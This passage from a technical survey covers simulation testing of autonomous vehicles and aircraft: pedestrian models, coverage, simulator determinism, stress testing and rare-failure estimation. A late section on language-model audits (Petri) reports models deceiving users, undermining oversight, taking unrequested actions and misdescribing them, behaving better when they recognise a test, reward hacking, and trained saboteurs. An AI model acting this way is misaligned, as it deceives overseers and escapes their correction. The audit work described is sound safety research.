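Chance and colleagues let their simulated pedestrians make decisions during the run. They ran each of four behaviours 1,000 times on their 99 m road. The table gives the share of tests with three pedestrians that were effective, meaning that a pedestrian entered the zone 12 to 21 m ahead of the car.

| Behaviour | Rule | Effective tests | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
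| Random | Each second, stand still or step in any of four directions | 42.7% | 23 |
| Constrained random | Walk along the pavement and cross at a random moment | 56.0% | 82 |
| Proximity | Walk along the pavement and cross when the car is within 22.5 m | 85.5% | 86 |
| Election | As for proximity, but only the pedestrian nearest the car crosses | 71.7% | 235 |

The proximity rule doubled the share of effective tests compared with random movement. Part of the gain came from keeping pedestrians on the pavement until they crossed, which raised the share from 42.7% to 56.0%. The rest came from making them react to the car, which took only four more lines of code. The election rule did less well because only one pedestrian per test could enter the zone, but it avoids having three people step out together, which looks odd.

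With one pedestrian on the road, the goal-directed rules produced more than twice as many effective tests as random movement. As the number of pedestrians rose towards 20, the methods' results converged, because with so many people somebody was likely to enter the zone anyway.

The car in this experiment never brakes, so the results measure how often a driver would face a challenge, not how often it would fail. The two rates can differ because a pedestrian who always sets off at the same distance creates much the same challenge each time. The random pedestrian is more likely to expose the fault in a driver that copes with that challenge but fails when somebody steps out, hesitates and turns back.

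### Pedestrians who plan ahead

Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, added two more types of pedestrian to the same road. One uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term reward of each action by trial and error. The other uses model predictive control. At each step it forecasts what will happen and looks for the path with the lowest cost, where

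cost = w₁ × (distance from the car, added up over time) + w₂ × (time spent in the road) + w₃ × (number of changes of direction)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the balance between the three terms. The first term draws the pedestrian towards the car, which makes for a useful test. With that term alone, she would chase the car down the road, so the other two discourage her from lingering in the road or zigzagging.

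Franco-Vivo tested each type in groups of one to five, with five runs of 100 tests for each group size.

| Pedestrian type | Effective tests, one pedestrian | Effective tests, five pedestrians | Computing time, one pedestrian (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8% | 22.8% | 0.7 |
| Constrained random | 5.6% | 29.8% | 0.7 |
| Proximity | 11.2% | 38.6% | 2.8 |
| Election | 11.2% | 34.0% | 2.8 |
| Q-learning | 16.0% | 40.2% | 5.0 |
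| Predictive control | 14.1% | 37.0% | 10.3 |

A single Q-learning pedestrian produced four times as many effective tests as a random one. But with five pedestrians, the results for the four goal-directed types were too close for 500 tests to rank them reliably, and the simple proximity rule did about as well as the two types that plan ahead. The rates were also far below those reported by Chance and colleagues, whose random pedestrians in groups of three produced effective tests 42.7% of the time. Details such as how often a random pedestrian changes direction probably explain much of the difference, so neither set of percentages will hold in another simulator.

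Franco-Vivo also counted how many different situations each type produced. The random pedestrian did very well, partly because it moves erratically and ends up in places where real pedestrians seldom go. A test also stops as soon as somebody enters the zone ahead of the car, so a pedestrian who gets there quickly leaves less time for other situations to arise. In small groups, the types that were better at challenging the car therefore covered fewer situations.

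The predictive-control pedestrian had the best score for natural behaviour, but this was almost guaranteed. Its controller minimises time spent in the road, and the scoring system that Chance and colleagues devised for this road deducts points for that time. Only a comparison with recordings of people could establish whether the simulated pedestrian walks like a person.

### Measures of coverage

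Each of these experiments measured coverage against a different list.

| Measure | Share of what |
|---|---|
| Code coverage | Lines of the agent's program that ran in at least one test |
| Requirement coverage | Requirements that at least one test gave the monitor a chance to check |
| Scenario coverage | Listed scenarios that the tester ran |
| Situation coverage | Listed arrangements of road users and conditions that occurred at some moment |
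| Pairwise coverage | Pairs of values of two different settings that occurred together in at least one test |

A single scenario, such as "a pedestrian waits at the kerb and may cross", can lead to many situations, such as "a pedestrian is one metre into the road, 15 m ahead of a car doing 9 m/s". In Franco-Vivo's study, scenario coverage added nothing to what situation coverage had already revealed.

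Code coverage suits the table-building robot because its programmers wrote a separate branch for each decision. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, which performs the same calculations on every input. Processing a single image can run every line of the program, whether or not the network recognises a pedestrian in it.

Pairwise coverage is a way to deal with the huge number of combinations. Suppose that a driving test has ten settings, such as weather, time of day and the pedestrian's speed, and that each can take five values. Testing every combination would require

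5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 tests

There are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 ways to choose two settings, and each choice allows 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, which makes

45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs

Each test covers 45 of these pairs, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests. With ten settings, some pairs have to repeat across tests, so 25 is not quite enough, but a few dozen tests are.

Pairwise testing works well if one or two settings are enough to cause a failure. Suppose a car fails only in rain, at dusk, when the pedestrian is running. Three settings with five values each have 125 combinations, and 40 tests can include at most 40 of them. A set of tests with 100% pairwise coverage could therefore miss this failure, and probably would.

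Full coverage of a list has other limits. The list may omit a setting that matters, such as whether the pedestrian is carrying a large mirror. Testing five walking speeds leaves the speeds in between untested. An agent that fails in one run out of ten will usually pass an item that is tested only once. Coverage also counts a test whether the agent passes or fails, and even full coverage does not give a failure probability. Coverage is most useful for identifying items that have not been tested at all.

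### Whether a simulator repeats a test exactly

A tester who finds a failure wants to run the same test again to find the cause and check the repair. Many driving simulators run on game engines, and game designers care more about smooth play than exact repetition. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) measured how closely repeated runs matched in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. They gave cars and pedestrians fixed routes, ran each of six tests 1,000 times, and recorded the position of every car and pedestrian every tenth of a second. They also ran other programs on the same computer to vary its workload.

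For each test, the table gives the largest standard deviation in any agent's position at any moment. The last column leaves out data from after a collision and all runs with the computer above 75% load.

| Test | Largest spread | Largest spread before a collision, at up to 75% load |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
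| A car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | practically none |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically none | practically none |

Chance and colleagues considered a spread of up to 1 cm acceptable, since a larger one could make it hard to tell a near miss from a collision. CARLA met this standard only under the restrictions in the last column. About five seconds after a car hit a pedestrian, even a second, uninvolved car strayed from its usual path.

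Variation between runs can be rare enough to miss. In a preliminary experiment, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three differed by more than 10 cm. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had a 74% chance of seeing no difference.

The spread seems to come partly from how the computer divides processing time among programs. Giving the simulator priority reduced the spread under heavy load but did not eliminate it. The cars in these tests followed fixed routes. A learned driver instead reacts to what it senses, so a small difference early in a run could change a later decision.

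Repeating a simulation test can still give a different result. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) ran one CARLA test five times with the same random seed and got two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision and then diverged. With a pass mark of 50, the same driver would pass some runs and fail others. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), an earlier study found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning that their results can vary between runs.

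Other simulators vary for other reasons. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeated one simulation 30 times and got different results even without simulated sensor noise. It attributes the differences to programs that exchange messages at slightly different times and a steering controller that does not always find the same solution. In two of the robot simulators in *GPUSimBench* (2026), parallel copies of a test diverged, but repeating the whole batch gave the same overall results.

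Flaky tests make repairs hard to judge. Suppose a test fails in 30% of runs and an engineer makes a change that has no effect. A single rerun will pass 70% of the time, and the engineer may conclude that the change worked. Requiring nine reruns to all pass brings the chance of this mistake below 5%.

One response is to shorten the failing test. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) remove parts of a test, rerun the rest several times, and keep the cut if the same failure still occurs about as often. They tried this on a lift-dispatching system, a small wheeled robot and a robot arm controlled by a learned model. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the cuts removed events that had added only random variation.

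*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each test in two simulators and prioritizes the tests on which they agree. This filters out many quirks of a single simulator, but could also filter out a real failure that only the better simulator can reproduce.

*Beyond Infraction Scores* instead accepts the variation, treats each run as one sample, and widens its margins of error. This is sensible for estimating averages, since real traffic never repeats exactly either. But the variation in a game engine comes from processor load and collision physics, so there is no reason to expect it to match the variation in real traffic.

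### Generated worlds

In all these experiments, programmers built the road and wrote the rules for how people move. A world model is instead a neural network that learns from recordings to generate what happens next, including what the agent would see. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo announced in February 2026, is the version of Genie 3 that generated the simulated tornado and elephant. It produces both camera images and lidar measurements. Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, which contains no lidar, so Waymo trained it further to produce lidar.

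Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can make the car drive differently from a recorded trip. They can change the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. Or they can describe a change in words, such as snow or nightfall. The model can also turn dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded in the same scene.

Waymo's older method reconstructed scenes from recorded images. These reconstructions fail when the simulated car strays far from the recorded route, because the cameras never captured the view from there. The world model generates the missing view, so the scene stays convincing but part of it is invented. The lidar data in a converted dashcam video is also invented, because the dashcam never measured distances. Long scenes are even harder to generate, and Waymo uses a more efficient version of the model for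 them. Its announcement includes examples but no measurements of how often the generated scenes are wrong.

### Requested, realised and valid coverage

If a tester asks a world model for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night, it may generate a dry afternoon with no pedestrian. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose a way to keep track of this. Requested coverage records the conditions that the tester asked for, and realised coverage records those that actually occurred. Valid coverage includes only conditions backed by plausible runs that are neither duplicates nor products of a simulator error. If a tester requests 20 conditions, 16 occur and 12 of those have valid runs, then

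realised share of requests = 16/20 = 80%
valid share of realised conditions = 12/16 = 75%
valid share of requests = 12/20 = 60%

The overall coverage figure in WM-Cov combines single conditions with pairs of conditions, because failures often need two things to coincide.

Simulator errors can account for most of the dangerous-looking events in a test. Cui and colleagues examined 1,219 such events from TeraSim, a traffic simulator that generates hazardous situations. They classified 690 as artefacts, such as an emergency stop where two pieces of the road map did not join up. Of the rest, 230 were valid failures of the driving system and 299 were valid dangerous moments without a confirmed failure. Treating every event as a failure would have overstated the number of valid failures more than fivefold.

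Picking 100 of these events for coverage alone gave 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts. Picking 100 with WM-Cov's method gave 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with only slightly lower coverage (22.9% instead of 24.3%). The method penalises events that already carry a high artefact score, which makes this result less impressive. Assigning the labels is the hard part. In a check of 141 events, the original and reviewed labels agreed completely on which events were artefacts, but they matched exactly in only 41% of cases, mainly because of disputes about duplicates.

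Cui and colleagues tested the bookkeeping on a generated world using DriveArena, in which one program moves the traffic and a generative model, WorldDreamer, generates the car's camera images. They requested 360 runs, covering two learned driving models (UniAD and VAD), two durations and six descriptions of the conditions, such as fog at dawn with cyclists.

| Driver | Duration | Runs requested | Complete runs |
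|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 5 s | 90 | 84 |
| UniAD | 7.5 s | 90 | 58 |
| VAD | 5 s | 90 | 90 |
| VAD | 7.5 s | 90 | 72 |

In total, 304 runs were complete and 56 were partial. Longer runs stopped early more often. In one group of 15, the simulator produced files but UniAD never responded, so those runs cannot be used to judge how safely it drives. Another 80 requests, on other routes and with only two of the six descriptions, produced 74 complete runs and six partial ones. Cui and colleagues did not assess how realistic the images were, so even a complete run might not be valid.

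WM-Cov also includes a rule for when to stop testing. A tester may stop when all of the following hold over a recent series of runs:

- valid coverage has almost stopped growing;
- hardly any new kinds of valid failure are appearing;
- the margin of error on the failure probability is small enough;
- the share of artefacts is below a set limit;
- no required condition is still missing.

The tester chooses the limits. In a trial on an artificial mixture of valid runs, duplicates and artefacts, WM-Cov stopped after 66 runs, while choosing runs for coverage alone took 109. But the trial checked only coverage growth, new kinds of failure and artefacts, not the margin of error. That condition matters because finding no new failures is weak evidence after so few runs. If the 66 runs were random draws, a kind of failure that occurs in 1% of runs would have a 52% chance of not having appeared. If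 about a fifth of the runs had failed, the 95% interval for the failure probability would be about 19 percentage points wide.

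## Simulation experiments that search for failures and estimate how often they occur

A failure that happens once in a million runs will probably not turn up in a few thousand tests, whether a tester scripts the simulated people or lets them act at random. Search programs use the result of each run to choose the next run, which can expose such a failure much sooner. Related methods then estimate how often it occurs.

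### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. As before, x is the list of disturbances in a run and f(x) is the resulting trace. A model of the surroundings gives each x a probability p(x).

| Task | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|
| Falsification | any x such that f(x) violates the specification |
| Most likely failure | the x with the largest p(x), among those for which f(x) violates the specification |
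| Failure probability | P = sum of p(x) over all x such that f(x) violates the specification |

Suppose a pedestrian waits in 90% of runs, walks across in 9.8%, runs across in 0.19%, and runs out, stops and turns back in 0.01%. The driver under test avoids her when she waits or walks but hits her whenever she runs. Falsification only has to find one of the two collisions. The most likely failure is the collision when she runs straight across, and the failure probability is 0.19% + 0.01% = 0.2%. Unlike falsification, these last two results require probabilities, so they are only as accurate as the model that supplies p(x).

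### Turning a specification into a score

If the monitor returns only "pass" or "fail", a search has nothing to guide it until it finds a failure. Testers therefore use robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies the specification. A program can calculate it by taking the smallest margin over time for "always", the largest margin over time for "eventually", the smaller of two margins for "and", and the larger of two for "or".

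Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Either separation alone is enough, so the margin at each moment is the larger of the two. An invented run might look like this:

| Moment | Horizontal distance (ft) | Vertical distance (ft) | Horizontal margin | Vertical margin | Larger margin |
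|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 20 | 1,500 | −80 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 900 | 90 | 400 | −10 | 400 |
| 3 | 300 | 160 | −200 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 800 | 250 | 300 | 150 | 300 |

The run's score is 60, the smallest value in the last column. If one pilot had climbed more slowly and the vertical distance at moment 3 had been 80 feet, the score would have been −20, which counts as a failure.

The search can now treat testing as a problem of minimising a number. It changes x slightly, runs the simulation again and keeps the change if the score falls. A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a near miss that no small change makes worse. Simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting a higher score, with probability

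exp(−β × increase in score)

With β = 0.05, the search accepts an increase of 20 about 37% of the time. Raising β during the search makes such steps rarer. Other methods generate new tests from the most dangerous ones found so far, or extend a tree of reachable situations towards a failure.

All of them depend on a score that falls as danger rises. The rules above compare feet of height directly with feet of distance, so the quantity with larger values can dominate. Testers can rescale the quantities only if they know the range of each. Small distances can also be harmless. A car passing someone standing at the kerb safely comes within a metre or two of them, and a search for small distances may return many such runs.

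### Adaptive stress testing

In many settings a determined search can almost always produce a collision. An oncoming car can swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid it. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely failure. Their method trains a second agent by reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances. At each step this agent observes the state s of the simulation, chooses a disturbance x and receives a reward:

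- during the run, ln p(x | s), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability in that state;
- at the end of a run that failed, a fixed bonus R;
- at the end of a run that passed, −d, where d is the distance by which it missed a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the agent gets the highest total reward for the most likely failure. Suppose each second a pedestrian carries on as before with probability 0.9, changes pace with probability 0.09 and darts forward with probability 0.01. The table compares three invented five-second runs.

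| What she does | Sum of logarithms | Outcome | Total if R = 0 | Total if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darts once | −5.03 | collision | −5.03 | 94.97 |
| Changes pace three times | −7.43 | collision | −7.43 | 92.57 |
| Carries on throughout | −0.53 | car misses her by 3 m | −3.53 | −3.53 |

Without a bonus, the uneventful run has the highest total, so the search returns a pass. With a bonus of R = 100, it returns the single dart, which is about 11 times as probable as the three changes of pace.

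Some simulators don't reveal their state. For these, the agent chooses the random seed at each step, and the simulator uses the seed to draw the disturbance. Repeating the same seeds leads back to the same situation, so the search can build a tree of seed sequences and explore the promising branches further. At each branching point it picks the seed with the largest

Q + c√(ln N / n)

Here Q is the average total reward after that seed, N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of times the search has tried the seed, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds the search has rarely tried. This technique, Monte Carlo tree search, requires only that the simulator produces exactly the same run when given the same seeds, which CARLA did not always do.

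### Near-collisions in the air

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and instructs them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. They counted a near mid-air collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow.

It found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, after 2,000 simulated flights per encounter, and in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. The encounters began with aircraft already likely to come close, so these figures are not accident rates. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters with equal computing time, plain random sampling found no near-collisions.

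In several failures, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond. An instruction to climb was sensible when the system issued it, but by the time the pilot obeyed, the aircraft was below the other one and climbed towards it. In simulations with three aircraft, the search found cases in which all three received conflicting messages and then the same instruction, so they approached each other without gaining vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and its developers already knew that this could fail with three. These cases resemble the feature interactions described earlier, because each pairwise message is reasonable on its own.

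Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the older system it was to replace, and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. They kept the ten best results from each of 2,700 starting positions. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these 27,000 flights, and those 28 came from 10 starting positions. A search for the reverse case found 39 flights, from 22 positions, in which TCAS alone failed. In large random samples ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions than TCAS, so the new system was safer overall but had some weaknesses that the old one lacked and that an average would have hidden.

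Some of the failures were due more to the simulated pilots than to ACAS X. In one group, a pilot flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. Real pilots receive an earlier alert about nearby traffic, which makes such blunders less likely, but the simulator did not model the alert's effect. When the search found no failure in an encounter, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether no failure was possible or the search had missed one.

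### The same search on the road

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars. It replaced the tree with a neural network that learns which disturbances lead to failure. The network found more likely failures than the tree did, with less effort. In the crossing scenario of *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), the search controls each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. The reward penalises a disturbance by its Mahalanobis distance, which for a single quantity is the number of standard deviations from its usual value. A pedestrian who suddenly sprints therefore receives a larger penalty than one who speeds up slightly.

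The most likely collision may still be one that the car could not have avoided. The same study uses formal rules of careful driving, like those Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed, to steer the search towards collisions in which the car broke a rule.

### Why a search keeps finding the same failure

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) point out in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that falsification tends to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. This happens in adaptive stress testing because, once the search has found a collision, it can increase its reward only by making that collision more likely or finding a more likely one. A second kind of collision that is half as likely receives a lower reward, even if engineers would learn more from it.

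A tester can add a bonus for runs that differ from earlier ones, but then has to define "different". Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, instead tried to sample from all failures in proportion to their natural frequency. Let v(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure. If disturbance x leads from s to s′, the method chooses x with probability

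p(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s)

Suppose a pedestrian has a 1% chance of stepping out in the next second. If she does, the chance of a collision is 50%. If she waits, the chance of a later collision is 0.1%. The overall chance of a collision is then v(s) = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599. The method makes her step out in 0.005/0.00599, or 83%, of runs and wait in the other 17%, so a tester sees both kinds of collision.

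With exact values of v, every run would end in failure. Calculating exact values for every state is feasible for two cars but not for five. For a left turn across traffic with four other cars, the team solved the problem for each of these cars separately and trained a neural network to combine the answers. The other cars could brake, accelerate, change their intention to turn or switch their turn signals on and off. In the table of results, a higher log-likelihood means that the failures needed behaviour that was less unusual.

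| How the method chooses disturbances | Runs that ended in a collision | Average log-likelihood of failures |
|---|---|---|
| At their assumed natural rates | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| All with equal probability | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| At rates refitted to earlier failures (the cross-entropy method) | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| By estimated failure probability | 22.2% | −0.95 |

In one of the collisions, a car signalled a turn but drove straight on, and the tested car pulled out in front of it. The method made such runs 200 times more frequent without relying on very strange behaviour. But it let only one car deviate at a time, which reduced the options per step from 2,401 to 28, so it could not find failures that require two drivers to do something odd at the same moment.

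### Automated audits of language-model agents

In conversations, where a program has no distance to a collision to minimise, one language model can search for failures in another. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, works this way. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, which has over 170 built-in starting points.

An audit begins with a seed, a short instruction that describes a situation to explore. For example, the target, which is the model under test, might work for a shop, have just refunded the wrong customer and be about to hear from a manager. An auditor model expands the seed into a detailed setting, writes the manager's and customer's messages, and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. After each reply from the target, the auditor chooses what to try next. It can also roll the conversation back a few turns and take another route. At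 the end, a judge model scores the transcript for deception, cooperation with harmful requests and other behaviours.

Anthropic's first trial used 111 seeds on 14 models and elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and help with human misuse. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds. Two auditor models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran all 181 seeds on every target, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target.

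Of the models available in January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best and rarely deceived users or helped with misuse, unlike earlier generations. Grok 4 stood out for often taking actions that nobody had asked for and then misdescribing them when questioned. The GPT models were the least likely to take such actions. Anthropic cautions that these scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on a largely arbitrary choice of how many seeds give a model an opportunity to misbehave. An audit is therefore a form of falsification, and a score of 0.05 does not mean that a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary conversations.

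Targets sometimes recognise that they are in a test and may then behave better than usual. Anthropic rewrote unrealistic seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. On Claude models, the two measures together led to a median drop of 47% in how often targets mentioned being tested. They also reduced the rate of unrequested actions in several models, apparently because the opportunity to misbehave came later in the more realistic scenarios, among routine material, and some targets missed it.

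In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how well audit transcripts pass for real use. Giving the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments raised the "realism win rate" from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking (gaming the check instead of doing the task). The rate of hacking did not change significantly. This suggests that earlier audits had not badly misjudged this behaviour, though most transcripts still did not pass for real ones.

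In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Version 3.0, released at the same time, lets testers adjust the auditor and the target separately. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

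### Mistakes by the judge

Petri 2.0 gives confidence intervals for its scores but no error rates for its judges. This matters because even a good judge can greatly distort the count of a rare behaviour. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain deception, and a judge flags 90% of these and 2% of the rest. It flags

90 + 198 = 288 transcripts

Only 31% of the flagged transcripts contain deception, and the apparent rate is 2.9% instead of 1%. If testers know both error rates, they can correct the total:

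true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 1%

To measure how often a judge model raises false alarms and how often it misses cases, people have to label a sample that includes transcripts the judge passed. Reading only the flagged transcripts reveals only the false alarms. Using three judges from different companies reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but all three may miss the same subtle lie.

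An audit can also miss a behaviour because the auditor never provokes it. In January 2026, Anthropic tested its audits for this weakness on models it had trained to sabotage the company, and concluded that the audits can catch an overt saboteur. A covert saboteur would be harder to catch.

### Why plain sampling is too slow

To estimate a failure probability P, the simplest method is to draw n random runs and divide the number of failures by n. The relative error, meaning the standard error divided by P, is

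√((1 − P) / (nP)) ≈ 1 / √(nP)

The product nP is the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If P is one in a million, this requires

n = 100 / 0.000001 = 100 million runs

At one second per run, a single computer would need over three years. The zero-failure rule needs far fewer runs, but it gives only an upper bound on the failure probability.

### Importance sampling

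A tester can make dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation and then correct for it. Importance sampling draws runs from a different distribution, q, and gives each run the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimate is the sum of the weights of all failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out carelessly, and the driver hits 2% of those who do. The true failure probability is 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002. In the simulation, half of the pedestrians step out carelessly. Of 10,000 runs, about 5,000 then contain a careless pedestrian and 100 end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

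100 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00002

The relative error is about 10%. Plain sampling would need five million runs for the same precision.

The ideal q is the distribution of failures. Every run drawn from it would fail and have a weight equal to P, so one run would be enough to determine P. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing P, but the cross-entropy method can approach it in steps by drawing some runs, refitting q to those that failed or came closest to failing, and repeating.

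In a long run, the weight is the product of one ratio per time step. If each ratio is 1.1, the product after 100 steps is almost 14,000, and a single failure with such a weight can dominate the estimate. If q almost never produces a certain kind of failure, however, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error will not be visible in the results.

This happened in an experiment by Delecki and colleagues, where one of the test systems balances a pendulum that can fall to the left or the right. The cross-entropy method learned to push the pendulum over in only one direction, and its estimate was 54% too low on average. Their own method chooses each disturbance based on the current state, so it can push the pendulum further in whichever direction the pendulum is already leaning. The table shows the average size of the error with 50,000 runs per estimate.

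| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| Fighter jet avoiding the ground | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

At the crossing, the method steered the pedestrian into the road and slowed her down there, which kept her in front of the car for longer. The "true" rates in the table are estimates from ten million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs produced about 196 failures, so the "true" rate has an error of about 7%, which is too large to confirm that the new method's error is as small as 6%. The driver at the crossing follows a simple formula. A learned driver may fail in more ways, and the method could miss some of them.

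### Splitting a rare event into stages

Instead of reweighting runs, a tester can break a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. Multilevel splitting uses the robustness score, which falls below zero in a failure. It sets a series of decreasing thresholds and multiplies the chances of passing from each to the next:

P = P(score < a₁) × P(score < a₂, given score < a₁) × … × P(score < 0, given score < the last threshold)

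The program begins with, say, 1,000 random runs and keeps the 100 with the lowest scores. It copies these until it has 1,000 again and makes small random changes to the copies, accepting only changes that keep the score below the cutoff for the lowest 100 and are consistent with the natural probabilities. It repeats this with the lowest 100 of each new set. If the runs reach failure after six stages, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

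If all runs were independent, six stages of 1,000 runs would give a relative error of about 23%, and reducing the error to 10% would take about 32,000 runs in total. Copies of the same run resemble one another, so the number of runs actually needed is higher, though still far below 100 million.

Splitting works well if failures develop through near misses. A car that brakes slightly too late will stop close to pedestrians before it hits one. But splitting can miss the failure if a car brakes perfectly for everyone except a person carrying a large mirror. The car's score doesn't reveal the problem in runs before the mirror appears, so the program may discard the few runs that would lead to that encounter.

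### Bayesian safety validation

When each simulation takes a lot of computation, even 32,000 runs may be too many. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that fits a fast statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts whether the system will fail in any untested situation and how uncertain that prediction is. In each round, the method selects three new tests: one in a likely situation where the prediction is uncertain, one that refines the boundary between predicted passes and failures, and one sampled from the situations where the model predicts a failure.

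The team applied this to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft comes in to land. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and counted a failure when the network did not detect the runway. After 333 rounds, the method had run 999 simulations and found 571 failures, whereas plain sampling would have found about six.

The 571 failures do not mean that the network misses the runway 57% of the time, since the method was looking for failures. To estimate the probability, the program divides the range of angles and distances into a grid and calculates

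P ≈ sum of p(x) over grid points with a predicted failure / sum of p(x) over all grid points

The estimate was 0.58% and settled after just over 400 simulations. Nobody knows the true value for this network, but the method's error was below 1% on three artificial problems with known answers.

All three kinds of test contribute to this accuracy. In a trial with 90 simulations, using all three gave an error of 3.6%. Refining the boundary alone gave an error of 94%, because the program traced the edge of one group of failures and missed another. The method's main limitation is that the grid grows quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 500 values for each of two variables has 250,000 points, while one for five variables would have about 31 trillion. A scene with several pedestrians who can change direction every second has far more than five variables, so sampling would have to replace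 the grid.

### Accelerated driving tests

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied importance sampling to traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. Most of the time, the cars around the tested vehicle drive as recorded traffic does. At critical moments, a neural network may make one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and the importance-sampling weights correct for this afterwards. Critical moments are so rare that the network would learn little from ordinary driving, so the team removed the uneventful steps from the training data and joined the remaining ones together.

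They then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while a computer added simulated traffic to what the car sensed. The method needed 1,000 to 100,000 times less driving than testing in natural traffic would have. If a speed-up of 10,000 applied to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, 27,500 miles would be enough. However, a network trained to challenge one driver may be less efficient with another that fails in different situations, so the speed-up may not carry over to every new version of the software.

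### Forecasts of rare language-model behaviour

A language model may receive far more requests on its first day of service than testers could try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the model's riskiest responses from a much smaller test. For each request, they calculate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the behaviour in question. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, they can calculate this by multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive word, even when the chance is too small to observe by sampling.

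Most requests have a tiny elicitation probability, and the danger lies in the few with the highest. The forecast relies on a regularity from the statistics of extreme values, the mathematics used for floods and storms. If p is the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests, −ln(−ln p) tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase:

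| Requests | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

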